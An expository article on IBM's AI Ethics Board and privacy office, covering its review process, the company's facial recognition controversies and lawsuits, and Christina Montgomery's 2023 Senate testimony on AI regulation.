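# IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology and Its AI Ethics Board

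## How IBM set up its AI Ethics Board and how projects are reviewed, 2015 to 2024

IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology ("the Office") runs the company's governance of privacy, data and artificial intelligence. Its best-known body is the AI Ethics Board, a committee of IBM executives and researchers that sets company policy on AI and judges projects that raise ethical concerns. The board received its mandate in 2019, and IBM has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. Most public information about how the board works comes from IBM, through its website, case studies and interviews with the board's two chairs.

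IBM once sold mainly hardware but now sells mostly software and services, and its customers are businesses and governments. Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, listed Citibank, Lufthansa, L'Oréal and California's Sonoma County among the clients and partners for its AI. The people an IBM system affects are therefore usually the buyer's customers, job applicants or citizens, and IBM may have little control over how the buyer uses the product. In IBM's *Building trust in AI*, the company's privacy chief said it had over 400 legal entities in more than 170 countries and more than 250,000 employees.

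That privacy chief was Christina Montgomery, a lawyer who led the Office until 2025. She joined IBM as senior counsel in the mid-1990s and later spent almost five years as secretary to its board of directors. In 2019 she became chief privacy officer, a title IBM later widened to chief privacy and trust officer. She told Bryant, in *IBM's CPO 'on the cutting edge' of technology in privacy*, that IBM's privacy team had been fairly small before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Afterwards the company wanted someone close to its business leaders who could run privacy governance globally and make an AI ethics board work in practice. In April 2022 she also joined the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of 27 experts advising the US president, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022).

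Her co-chair, Francesca Rossi, had been an academic for 22 years and was a full professor of computer science at the University of Padua when she spent a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. She says in IBM's profile *Francesca Rossi* that conversations with artists and humanities scholars there turned her towards the ethics of her own field. She joined IBM in 2015 as its global leader for AI ethics.

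### From working group to mandate

Rossi began by gathering 40 colleagues to explore the subject, according to *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021). The group's work led to *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a paper IBM published in September 2016 under the name of Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president of IBM Research. In it, Banavar committed the company to an internal "Cognitive Ethics Board" ("cognitive computing" was IBM's preferred term for AI at the time). The other commitments were a company-wide ethics curriculum, a research programme, participation in industry and government initiatives, and regular meetings with academics, policymakers, non-profit groups and business leaders.

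Banavar gave the future board the task "to discuss, advise and guide", which is an advisory role. Five years later, Ganapini (2021) quoted the same commitment in *Responsible Use of Technology* with "eventually govern" added in brackets. Banavar also recommended that product teams obtain an ethics adviser's assessment as part of ordinary product management. IBM's later review process, which has an adviser in each business unit, looks much like what he recommended.

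Meanwhile IBM helped to found the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, non-profits and universities that shares good practice. IBM dates this to 2016, Green and Lim to 2017. In January 2017 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented "principles for the cognitive era" to employees and spoke about responsible AI at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, as Fortune (2017) reported. There were three, and their text is in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*:

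- Purpose: AI exists "to augment human intelligence", and the systems "will and should remain within human control".
- Transparency: IBM "will make clear" when and why its products use AI, where the main data and expertise come from, how it trains the systems, and that clients own their business models and intellectual property.
- Skills: IBM "will work to help students, workers and citizens" learn to use AI and do the new jobs it creates.

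In 2018 IBM replaced them with its Principles for Trust and Transparency. Under these three principles, AI is meant to augment human intelligence, "data and insights belong to their creator", and any new technology, AI included, "must be transparent and explainable".

The changes are small, but they show that IBM had its clients in mind. Skills was no longer a principle and became supporting text under the first one. Ownership of data, previously the last item under transparency, became the second principle. By "creator" IBM means its client, because the explanatory text assigns to clients both their data and any insights IBM's AI draws from it. A bank's borrowers are not creators in this sense, even though their records make up much of the bank's data. The second principle is a commercial assurance to buyers, and the privacy commitments beneath it cover the protection of individuals.

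IBM placed five "Pillars of Trust" under the principles, and each pillar had a software toolkit. The descriptions here follow IBM's public web page *AI ethics* as it stood in 2024.

| Pillar | How IBM describes it | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Good design "does not sacrifice transparency" for the sake of a smooth experience | AI Explainability 360 |
| Fairness | AI that is "properly calibrated" can help people to choose more fairly | AI Fairness 360 |
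| Robustness | AI used for crucial decisions "must be secure and robust" | Adversarial Robustness 360 |
| Transparency | Openness "reinforces trust", and disclosure is the best way to promote it | AI FactSheets 360 |
| Privacy | AI must "prioritize and safeguard" the privacy and data rights of consumers | AI Privacy 360 |

These descriptions are too vague for any real project to fail them. The toolkits are more exact. AI Fairness 360, for instance, contains 70 measures of fairness and 10 algorithms for reducing bias, according to Green and Lim. But a developer still has to make an ethical judgement about which measures to use.

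IBM also wrote a practical guide for designers and developers, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (later edition, 2022). It sets out five practices: considering outcomes, aligning with users' norms and values, minimising bias, ensuring explainability and protecting user data. Each comes with questions for a team to discuss, such as whose values the system reflects and how the team will track its ethical choices after launch.

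Accounts differ on when the board itself began. IBM (2024) dates its formation to 2019 in a five-year review, and writes in an anniversary article that the board "received its mandate" that year. Reuters put the founding in 2018, in a report that Euronews ran as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021). Jesus Mantas, a board member, also traces the board's work to 2018 in reflections that IBM published for the anniversary. The most likely explanation is that an advisory group came first and that IBM gave it authority to make decisions in 2019, the year from which Ganapini dates the joint chairmanship of Montgomery and Rossi. The added words "eventually govern" fit that reading, though none of these accounts describes the sequence.

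### Who oversees whom

The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, is at the top of this structure. It oversees the board and helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance, according to Montgomery and Rossi's article for IBM. The committee also determines IBM's objectives on regulation and public policy, according to Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* The same executives therefore decide what IBM wants from lawmakers and supervise the board that reviews its projects.

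In 2021 the board had about 20 members, all department leaders, according to Reuters. The members IBM named in 2024 include its heads of sustainability and corporate social responsibility, a research fellow and a policy specialist. They also include people with products or services to sell, such as the general manager responsible for data and AI software products and a managing partner of the company. All of them work for IBM. Its members therefore know the business and can get the board's decisions carried out, but none could object publicly without risking their job.

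Below the board, each business unit has one or more AI Ethics Focal Points, employees trained in AI ethics who are the first to assess a project. Each unit also has Privacy and AI Leads, whom IBM lists among the board's supporting groups without describing their duties. Employees in a volunteer advocacy network promote the principles within their own teams and contribute to the board's working groups. Green and Lim explain that IBM has all these layers because a central board cannot by itself oversee a workforce of that size spread over about 175 countries.

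A small project office under the chief privacy officer links the parts of this structure. It helps draw up the board's agendas and keeps members informed about company strategy and the industry, which gives the Office a good deal of practical influence over what the board discusses. It is less clear whom the Office reports to. IBM's five-year review places the board under the Policy Advisory Committee but does not identify the executive above Montgomery. She told Bryant that her team had the attention of senior leadership, but that does not establish whom the team reports to.

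### How a use case assessment works

IBM's review, which it calls a use case assessment, covers the proposed use of a particular system by particular people for a particular purpose. In IEEE Spectrum's *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (2025), Rossi explained that IBM reviews uses because a technology's risk depends on the context in which people deploy it, so checking the software for fairness or explainability is not enough.

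The most detailed public description of the process is Reed's, which appeared on IBM's website and summarises a 2023 case study by the research firm Gartner. When somebody notices an ethical issue in a project, the business unit's Focal Point opens an assessment and asks what the system is for, how risky it is, who the end user will be, whether it could cause harm and whether it would violate anyone's rights. The Focal Point then checks whether the project would handle data safely and comply with privacy law and the relevant industry's rules. Next, the Focal Point consults the board's earlier decisions and a list of uses that always need the board's approval, and finally compares the project with the five pillars. IBM's five-year review adds the question of whether someone could later use the technology for a harmful purpose that nobody intended.

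If the risk is low, the Focal Point can agree on any precautions with the project team and close the case. Higher-risk cases go to the board with a formal risk assessment. Gartner listed speed among the benefits of this arrangement, since low-risk projects need not wait for a committee and the board has fewer cases to review.

The same arrangement relies heavily on the Focal Point, who works for the business unit that wants the project to go ahead. An assessment also begins only when someone has seen a problem. The main safeguard against both weaknesses is the list of uses that must go to the board, because it removes the decision from the unit. Neither Reed nor IBM's review reproduces that list or explains how low risk is separated from higher risk, so an outsider cannot tell how much the safeguard covers.

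Cases come to the board from research projects and client requests, and some concern IBM's own workforce. Jon Lester, a vice president for human resources technology, took several proposals to the board before joining it. Montgomery told Bryant that by the time a case reaches the board, the question is whether IBM should offer something, not whether it can. IBM's accounts do not explain whether the board votes or whether the Policy Advisory Committee can overrule it. By comparison, Reuters reported that a Google committee of similar size voted unanimously in 2020 against building a credit-scoring system for a financial firm.

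The board can let a project proceed, attach conditions or turn it down. IBM calls the conditions guardrails, and its five-year review gives no examples. *Everyday Ethics* gives some idea of what they might be, using an invented hotel chain that wants a voice assistant in its rooms. The project team has the assistant delete the audio it records every five seconds while it waits for the wake word, and lets guests switch it off. When the team finds that the hotel's old guest data has produced a biased model, it retrains the model on a larger and more varied set. It also assures the hotel's managers that nobody will use data on race or gender to target or exclude groups of guests. IBM wrote the example to teach designers, not to record a board decision, but a reviewer could require similar measures.

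The best evidence of an actual board decision is a refusal that Montgomery described to Reuters. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. The board declined, although the purpose of protecting people's health was respectable. It concluded that people could do the checks manually, and that this would intrude less on privacy because no photographs would be stored in an AI database.

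The board's reasoning went beyond its published criteria, which cover whether a use is harmful, lawful, similar to earlier cases and consistent with the pillars. The board also asked whether the client needed the technology at all, given a less intrusive way to do the same job. Privacy lawyers call this a necessity test, and its use here suggests that the board's privacy expertise shaped the result. The retained photographs are also relevant to the question about misuse, because stored images of faces can be used for purposes unrelated to fever. This account relies on Montgomery's word, and Reuters did not name the client. IBM ended its facial-recognition service soon afterwards.

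IBM (2023), introducing the Gartner study, states that it makes the results of completed reviews available to all employees. This helps past decisions serve as precedent, because a Focal Point with a new proposal can see how the board treated an older one.

### Privacy machinery put to work on AI

Use case assessments cover projects that raise ethical questions. IBM uses its Integrated Governance Program, which it built by expanding its privacy programme, for the more routine work of tracking which AI systems it has, who is responsible for them and which rules apply.

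IBM laid the groundwork for its AI governance while preparing for the GDPR. It had managed privacy law country by country, but complying with the regulation called for a global approach. IBM describes a three-year programme, led by its privacy and data offices, that used thousands of resources from across the company before enforcement began in May 2018. The law requires companies to record what personal data they process and why. A company that has done this for thousands of applications already has much of what it needs to inventory its AI: a list of systems, a person responsible for each and a way to send that person questions.

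In 2022 the Office extended these tools to AI. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* presents this as the launch of a Privacy and AI Management System, while *Building trust in AI* describes an upgrade of an existing one and reports more than 5,500 applications and processes under management. Staff use OpenPages, IBM's own compliance software, to identify AI systems and to collect compliance information from the systems and their owners, according to a paper from the Chief Privacy Office (IBM, 2023).

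The Integrated Governance Program also adds what IBM calls an AI Baseline, a set of principles common to the various regulations and voluntary commitments. The board contributes to this baseline. IBM aims to meet new laws largely with existing processes, so that it can comply continuously instead of reacting to each new rule. Montgomery (2024) writes that IBM later used the programme in creating Granite, its family of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.

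Reusing the privacy system makes sense because it is quicker than building a second bureaucracy. IBM reports that it set up one new company-wide programme in six weeks. But an inventory is only as accurate as the answers system owners give, and it suits legal duties better than questions like the one about fever checks, where the objection was that a simpler method would do. The accounts of how well the system works come from case studies that promote software IBM sells. They are good evidence of what the company built but weak evidence of how much harm it has prevented.

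### What IBM has disclosed about outcomes

The most substantial outside study, *Responsible Use of Technology*, has a similar limitation. The World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University published it in September 2021, as the second in a series of company case studies, after one on Microsoft. Its stated purpose was to present IBM's experience to encourage other organisations to adopt similar practices. Green, of the Markkula Center, and Lim, of the Forum, wrote in their summary that there might "over time" be ways to measure the successes and failures of such programmes. Ganapini, who reviewed the study favourably, disclosed that she was working with a research team at IBM under Rossi.

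IBM's five-year review would have been the natural place for such measurements. It includes several figures, such as more than 600 suppliers trained in technology ethics by the end of 2023 and more than 60 AI risks in the company's public catalogue, but not the number of projects that Focal Points assessed, cases that reached the board, or proposals that the board changed or refused. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the fever-check refusal was one of hundreds or one of a handful. Rights activists told Reuters in 2021 that competitive pressure limits how open company ethics committees can be, and some of IBM's decisions involve clients' confidential plans. But a yearly total would reveal none of those plans, and IBM presumably has the records to compile one, since it shares review results with its whole workforce.

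## Facial recognition and the charge of ethics-washing, 2018 to 2023

IBM publishes no figures on the board's decisions, so the best way to see whether IBM's principles changed its business is to follow one technology. Facial recognition is the best documented because researchers tested IBM's software, journalists obtained internal papers about it, and people whose faces IBM had analysed sued the company.

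### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research measured how often three commercial programs misjudged whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. They first examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. A program could score well on sets like these while failing on darker faces.

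They therefore built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". They ran the tests in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Group | IBM | Microsoft | Face++ |
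|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

IBM had the widest gap of the three, which its overall error rate of 12.1% did not show. Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether lower-quality photographs from some African parliaments could explain the result. They analyzed the South African photographs separately, because these were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. IBM's error rate on them was still 33.1% for darker-skinned women, compared with 1.6% for lighter-skinned men.

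These errors are in classifying gender, not in identifying individuals, so they do not show how often police would pick out the wrong suspect. In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Buolamwini argued that the two tasks rely on the same data-driven techniques.

IBM received the results in December 2017 and did not dispute them. In its written response, excerpted on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, the company said it had already spent nine months on a new version with different training data. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT that the new model used half a million images with a better balance of types. IBM had tested the model against the questions Buolamwini raised, but Puri said it "isn't specifically a response to her paper".

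The new version made fewer errors, but the size of the improvement depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, a tenfold reduction, but it counted only the cases in which the software was more than 99% confident. When researchers repeated the original test in August 2018 and counted every answer, the error rate was 16.97%, about half what it had been little over a year earlier.

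### Video search by skin tone

In September 2018, reporters showed that the problem went beyond accuracy. Type Investigations' *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology* (2018), also published by The Intercept, drew on confidential company documents and interviews with people who had built IBM's video software for the New York police.

The software took stills of passers-by from street cameras and labelled them by details such as clothing colour. An officer could then search hours of video for anyone who matched a description. The software sorted people by appearance and did not establish who they were, so it was not strictly facial recognition. By 2012 IBM was using police footage of New Yorkers, without their knowledge, to develop searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. IBM included some of these search features in a product it released in 2013.

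The police said they had told their testers not to use the skin-tone search, to avoid any appearance of racial profiling, and had stopped using the program in 2016. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who worked on it, said it was misleading to claim that the police had simply tested and rejected such features. He said IBM would not have explored them if the police had told the company they weren't interested. According to the police, IBM came back in 2016 or early 2017 with a version that could search by ethnicity, and they turned it down. IBM nevertheless released a product in 2017 that let users search body-camera footage with tags such as "Asian", "Black" and "White".

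That year, Rometty presented IBM's first AI principles. They did not cover discrimination or surveillance, so they did not rule the product out. IBM's conduct in 2018 is harder to reconcile with its commitment to transparency. It had promised to disclose the main sources of data behind its AI, yet it declined to comment on its use of the police footage. When the reporters asked about racial profiling, IBM did not address the question, replying instead that it had been one of the first companies to adopt principles for trust and transparency and that it was releasing data on a million images to help reduce bias in facial analysis.

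In March 2019 the same reporter, George Joseph, revealed that IBM had sold its video software in 2012 to Davao City in the Philippines, where Human Rights Watch had already found evidence that police appeared to be complicit in death squads. IBM withdrew the product that April. Type Investigations' *IBM Withdraws Video Analytics Surveillance Product Following Media Scrutiny* (2019) cites a trade website, IPVM, which attributed the withdrawal to the press coverage and poor sales. IBM gave the reporters no explanation, so its ethical principles may have had little to do with the decision.

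### A million faces from Flickr

In January 2019, IBM released the data it had mentioned to the reporters. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) started with 100 million photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr. They kept only those with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a picture, and a clear face looking roughly towards the camera. This left 970,000 faces. Software then used ten methods to record attributes of each face, including the distances between its features, its symmetry, its skin colour, and its estimated age and gender.

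Merler and colleagues wanted better ways to measure how faces differ, so that developers could build training data that represents everyone. They acknowledged that their own dataset was not balanced, because Flickr's users are not typical of the world's population, and that the model they used to estimate age was unlikely to be fair.

NBC News then reported that IBM had "scraped" the photographs without consent. David Harlow, a health lawyer, objected to the word in *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019), pointing out that the pictures were licensed. This is a good answer on copyright, but the licence came from the photographer. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) noted that the people in the pictures had not agreed to anything. Jessamyn West, who had taken 15 of the photographs, told Axios she was concerned about "mission creep", in which permission given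 for one purpose ends up covering another.

IBM defended the project as noncommercial research. It said that only verified researchers had access and that both photographers and subjects could opt out. But according to Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, NBC's reporter found it "almost impossible" to have pictures removed, because IBM required photographers to email links to them. Subjects photographed by strangers would rarely have known that the pictures existed.

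Better consent would not have resolved a problem raised by Woody Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science. Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* reproduces his comment that the technology can be very harmful when it is inaccurate and becomes more oppressive as its accuracy improves. Diversity in Faces was a reasonable response to Gender Shades, but it did not address the concerns about the New York software, because a program that reads dark skin more accurately is also better at searching a crowd for people with dark skin.

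### The lawsuits in Illinois

The consent objection reached the courts through Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which, as ID Tech Wire summarises it, requires organisations to disclose their use of biometric technology and obtain explicit consent from the people concerned. In January 2020 Steven Vance brought a proposed class action against IBM. According to *Class Action Accuses IBM of 'Flagrant Violations' of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*, the central allegation was that IBM had collected, stored and shared face scans of more than a million people.

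IBM asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that BIPA excludes photographs and information derived from them and did not reach IBM's conduct outside Illinois. In September 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras found the first argument unpersuasive and the second premature, according to Law Street Media's *Court Denies Most of IBM's Motion to Dismiss in Biometric Data Suit*. Six of the eight claims went forward, as Biometric Update reported in *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

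No court decided whether IBM had broken the law. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that both sides agreed to end the case but gives no terms.

The plaintiffs also sued companies that had obtained the dataset. Microsoft and Amazon won summary judgment in October 2022 after arguing that BIPA does not apply outside Illinois, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft, Amazon granted summary judgement in biometric data privacy lawsuits*. A court dismissed most of the case against Google in 2024, and Google settled in 2025 after the plaintiffs amended their suit, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

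These related cases also cast doubt on IBM's account of the dataset as a research project. Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) notes that Microsoft and Amazon downloaded the data to see whether it would improve their own facial recognition products. Neither went on to use it. IBM's restriction to "verified researchers" evidently did not prevent two of the largest companies in the industry from obtaining the data.

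### Krishna's letter to Congress

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to members of Congress about racial justice, proposing work on police reform, responsible use of technology and wider access to skills. He also announced that IBM no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest step yet by a large technology company. Amazon and Microsoft announced narrower limits the same month. Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to police until there was a federal law.

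Krishna said IBM would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. He also wrote that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other companies' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

He did not define "general purpose". The term most naturally means a ready-made product that any customer can apply to any task, such as the service Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. On that reading, IBM could still build a system for one customer or connect another company's face-matching software to a client's database. It could also keep supporting existing clients, which it intended to do, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

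Two months later, for example, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would supply British police with a platform for searching law enforcement databases. The platform would use the existing Police National Database's biometric algorithm to look for matches, so IBM did not need to sell its own facial recognition software.

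The AI Ethics Board's part in the June decision is unclear. Its clearest connection is that it had turned down the request for fever checks a few months earlier. The board was therefore already weighing the privacy risks of facial recognition, but this doesn't show that it proposed or approved the withdrawal. The chief executive announced the decision, and Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* traces it to the protests and, further back, to Gender Shades.

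### The Home Office contract

The Home Office (2023), the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration, published a notice on 21 July 2023 that it had awarded IBM a contract for its "Biometrics Matcher Platform". The contract runs for five years, with options for up to three more, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher*. The notice first valued the contract at £65.6 million, but this was later corrected to £54.7 million, or about $70 million.

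The platform compares fingerprints and faces for immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations. IBM was to take over an existing system built by Fujitsu, write the rules that route each search, integrate the matching software and provide the computing capacity. The system can do one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a whole database to identify someone. One-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, only confirms that the user is the owner.

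At the end of August, Wilding's investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, described the contract as a return to the market IBM had left three years earlier. According to ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal*, Amnesty International argued that no form of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. TechSpot reported that the IBM web page carrying Krishna's letter appeared to have been gone since early 2022. The page's removal is weak evidence of a connection to the contract, which was awarded more than a year later.

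IBM replied that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment on facial recognition", according to WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). This is defensible as far as the product commitment goes, because a platform built to one government's specification is not general-purpose software in the ordinary sense. However, most people who read the headlines in 2020 would have thought IBM was leaving facial recognition altogether.

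The commitment on uses is the more serious test, and a custom design does not satisfy it. Krishna said IBM would not condone violations of human rights. If Amnesty is right about one-to-many matching, IBM is supporting such a violation, but if checking a visa applicant against a database is a legitimate task of government, IBM has kept its word. It is unclear from Krishna's letter which view IBM holds, because he named the abuses without specifying which uses count as abuses.

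### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using an ethics programme to improve a company's image or avoid regulation without changing what the company does. IBM is open to the charge partly because its ethics board is made up of employees and does not publish a list of what it has refused. IBM also sells governance software, so it can profit from a reputation for ethics even if the board never stops a sale.

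IBM's record on facial recognition strengthens the charge of ethics-washing. The company withdrew its products after bad publicity or in the middle of a national crisis. When asked about racial profiling, it cited its principles. It then made a promise loose enough to allow a government face-matching contract.

The best reply to the charge is that IBM built the skin-tone search, sold software to Davao City and released the ethnicity tags before the board received its mandate in 2019, so they are reasons for having a board rather than failures of the one IBM created. In 2020 the company also gave up a whole product line, while its competitors only paused sales to the police. IBM has a commercial reason to make its own programme work too, because it sells governance software and a scandal would put off customers.

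IBM's refusal in the fever-check case is the strongest evidence in its favor, because a company that cared only about appearances would have gained little by saying no. But it is a single example, and Montgomery's account is the only source for it.

The withdrawals of 2019 and 2020 show that IBM's business changed, which contradicts the crudest version of the charge. But bad publicity, ethical objections and, for the video software, weak sales were all reasons to withdraw, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the principles contributed. The Home Office contract would be a better test, because the revenue conflicted with a public commitment. If the board reviewed that contract, its reasons for letting it proceed would be better evidence about its independence than any of IBM's product withdrawals.

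## The Senate hearing of May 2023 and IBM's position on AI regulation, 2020 to 2026

IBM's promises on facial recognition applied only to itself, but since 2020 it has also argued for "precision regulation" of the whole industry. Under this approach, the law would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than the technology itself. Montgomery defended this position before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, where two other witnesses wanted the government to check powerful AI models before their release.

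### The 2020 proposal

The proposal dates from 21 January 2020, when Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, set out IBM's case. They were co-directors of the IBM Policy Lab, which develops the company's positions on technology law. The full text, which IBM (2023) later reposted, lists five duties for companies:

- Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal rules and for bodies such as an ethics board.
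- Assess every system's potential for harm, then examine high-risk uses in detail and keep records that others can audit.
- Tell consumers and businesses what an AI system is for, in proportion to the risk, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets.
- Be able to explain how a system reached a conclusion that could seriously affect someone.
- Test for bias and security, both before sale and after the system is in use.

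Hagemann and Leclerc would base a company's obligations on the risk and on its role. They distinguished "providers", which contribute research and tools, from "owners", which train or run a model in commercial use. If a bank used IBM's tools to build and run a lending model, the bank would be the owner. It would have to make sure the model complied with anti-discrimination law and, in many cases, keep retesting it. This division is sensible because the bank knows its borrowers and IBM doesn't, but it also leaves much of the continuing legal burden with IBM's customers.

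The proposal's enforcement is mild. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted governments to recognise existing standards bodies, fund places to test AI, and give some protection from liability to companies that certify their compliance with good practice. They thought companies could be induced to test properly without "potentially cumbersome" new AI rules. IBM already had an ethics board and a global leader for AI ethics, so it would have had to change little to meet the first duty.

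### What the three witnesses proposed

The hearing took place on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who has founded AI companies and often criticises the field.

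Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use one to assemble a desk or an airplane, and the rules for each product depend on its purpose. She asked Congress to apply the strictest rules to the riskiest uses, define which uses are high-risk, make companies disclose when people are dealing with AI, and require impact assessments for high-risk systems. She also wanted companies to have a lead ethics official and an ethics board, as IBM did. She wrote that regulating generative AI apart from its applications would be "a serious error".

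She also wanted the law to make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. This request does not fit the wrench analogy, because the duty would apply however the model was later used, so IBM's position was not only about regulating use.

In her testimony, she also wrote that the AI Ethics Board was "central" to IBM's 2020 decision to end its general-purpose facial recognition products. As the board's co-chair, she was not an independent source, and she didn't explain what the board did.

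Altman proposed that developers should need a licence from a new government agency to build or release models "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold should be. Altman said the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to base the threshold on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not think current models needed licences. He had in mind artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

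Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for drugs. Before releasing a system to perhaps 100 million people, a company would have to make a "safety case" to outside scientists, showing why the benefits outweigh the harms. An agency would then monitor the product and could order its withdrawal.

### Montgomery under questioning

Senator Lindsey Graham asked all three witnesses whether they wanted an agency to oversee AI. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said the country should build on its existing regulators. When Graham pressed her on whether it needed an agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so." He then asked whether developers should need a licence for such tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," she answered, and tried to bring the discussion back to defining risks. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could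 oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

Her reasons, she told Senator Chris Coons, were that existing regulators had said they could act within their own fields and that waiting for a new body might delay action on present harms. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Senator Cory Booker later reminded her that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked if she could imagine the need for a specialised AI agency. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. When he asked whether Congress should work on designing one, she answered "So, yes" after saying that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and to understand new risks.

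She was probably agreeing that the government needed more expertise while avoiding a commitment on where to put it, rather than changing her mind within two hours. Senator Peter Welch, who spoke after Booker, still counted only two of the three witnesses as supporters of an agency.

Montgomery was firmer in her written answers three weeks later. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) told Senator Dick Durbin that IBM wanted enforcement by "relevant regulatory agencies with technical expertise" and a way to identify harms that those agencies could not address. She did not ask for a new agency or for licences. She also wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on similar matters.

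Montgomery's written answers on lawsuits differ from what she said at the hearing. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a private right of action, a law that would let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible. Blumenthal suggested that this fitted the duty of care Montgomery had mentioned, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." In writing, she opposed a private right of action. She told Durbin that existing common law could settle most questions of liability, although IBM did not want AI companies to have the immunity that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online platforms. The written answers are the better guide to IBM's policy because the company had time to consider them.

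Blumenthal asked in writing about paying artists, journalists and others whose work goes into training data. Montgomery answered that developers should train on lawfully accessed data, and pointed to content licensing and to the files website owners use to tell automated programs to stay off their sites. She added that some uses of protected work may be lawful without permission.

In a later video, *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics*, Montgomery recalled that after three years of building accountability at IBM, she had rather taken it for granted. Hearing the calls for strict regulation, she realised that "not everyone is ready for this". This helps to explain why she differed from the other witnesses. She described rules that would suit a company with a review process, while they worried about companies whose safeguards might fail.

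### Regulating the use or the model

IBM mainly argues that the harm AI can do depends on how it is used. The same language model can recommend a restaurant or help decide who gets a mortgage, but only the mortgage decision can deprive someone of a home. Banking and health regulators already understand the decisions made in their sectors, so they can judge an AI system by the standards they apply to people. A law based on use also still works when the technology changes.

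At the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main difficulty with rules based on use, which is that a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke and for something that amounts to election fraud. She could not see how such rules would tell these apart, and thought Congress would have to do "a heck of a lot more". Her time ran out before Montgomery could reply. IBM could have answered that the law can punish the fraud and require disclosure in elections, as Montgomery had told Coons. But punishing the fraudster does little to make the tool safer, and no sector regulator is responsible for a product that millions of people use for many different purposes.

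A bank can test whether a model treats its borrowers fairly, but it is poorly equipped to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. By the time the bank has the model, many others have it too. Only the developer can run that second test before release, or let outsiders run it. The critics therefore have the better argument about dangers of this kind, while IBM's approach works well for lending, hiring and most of what its customers do.

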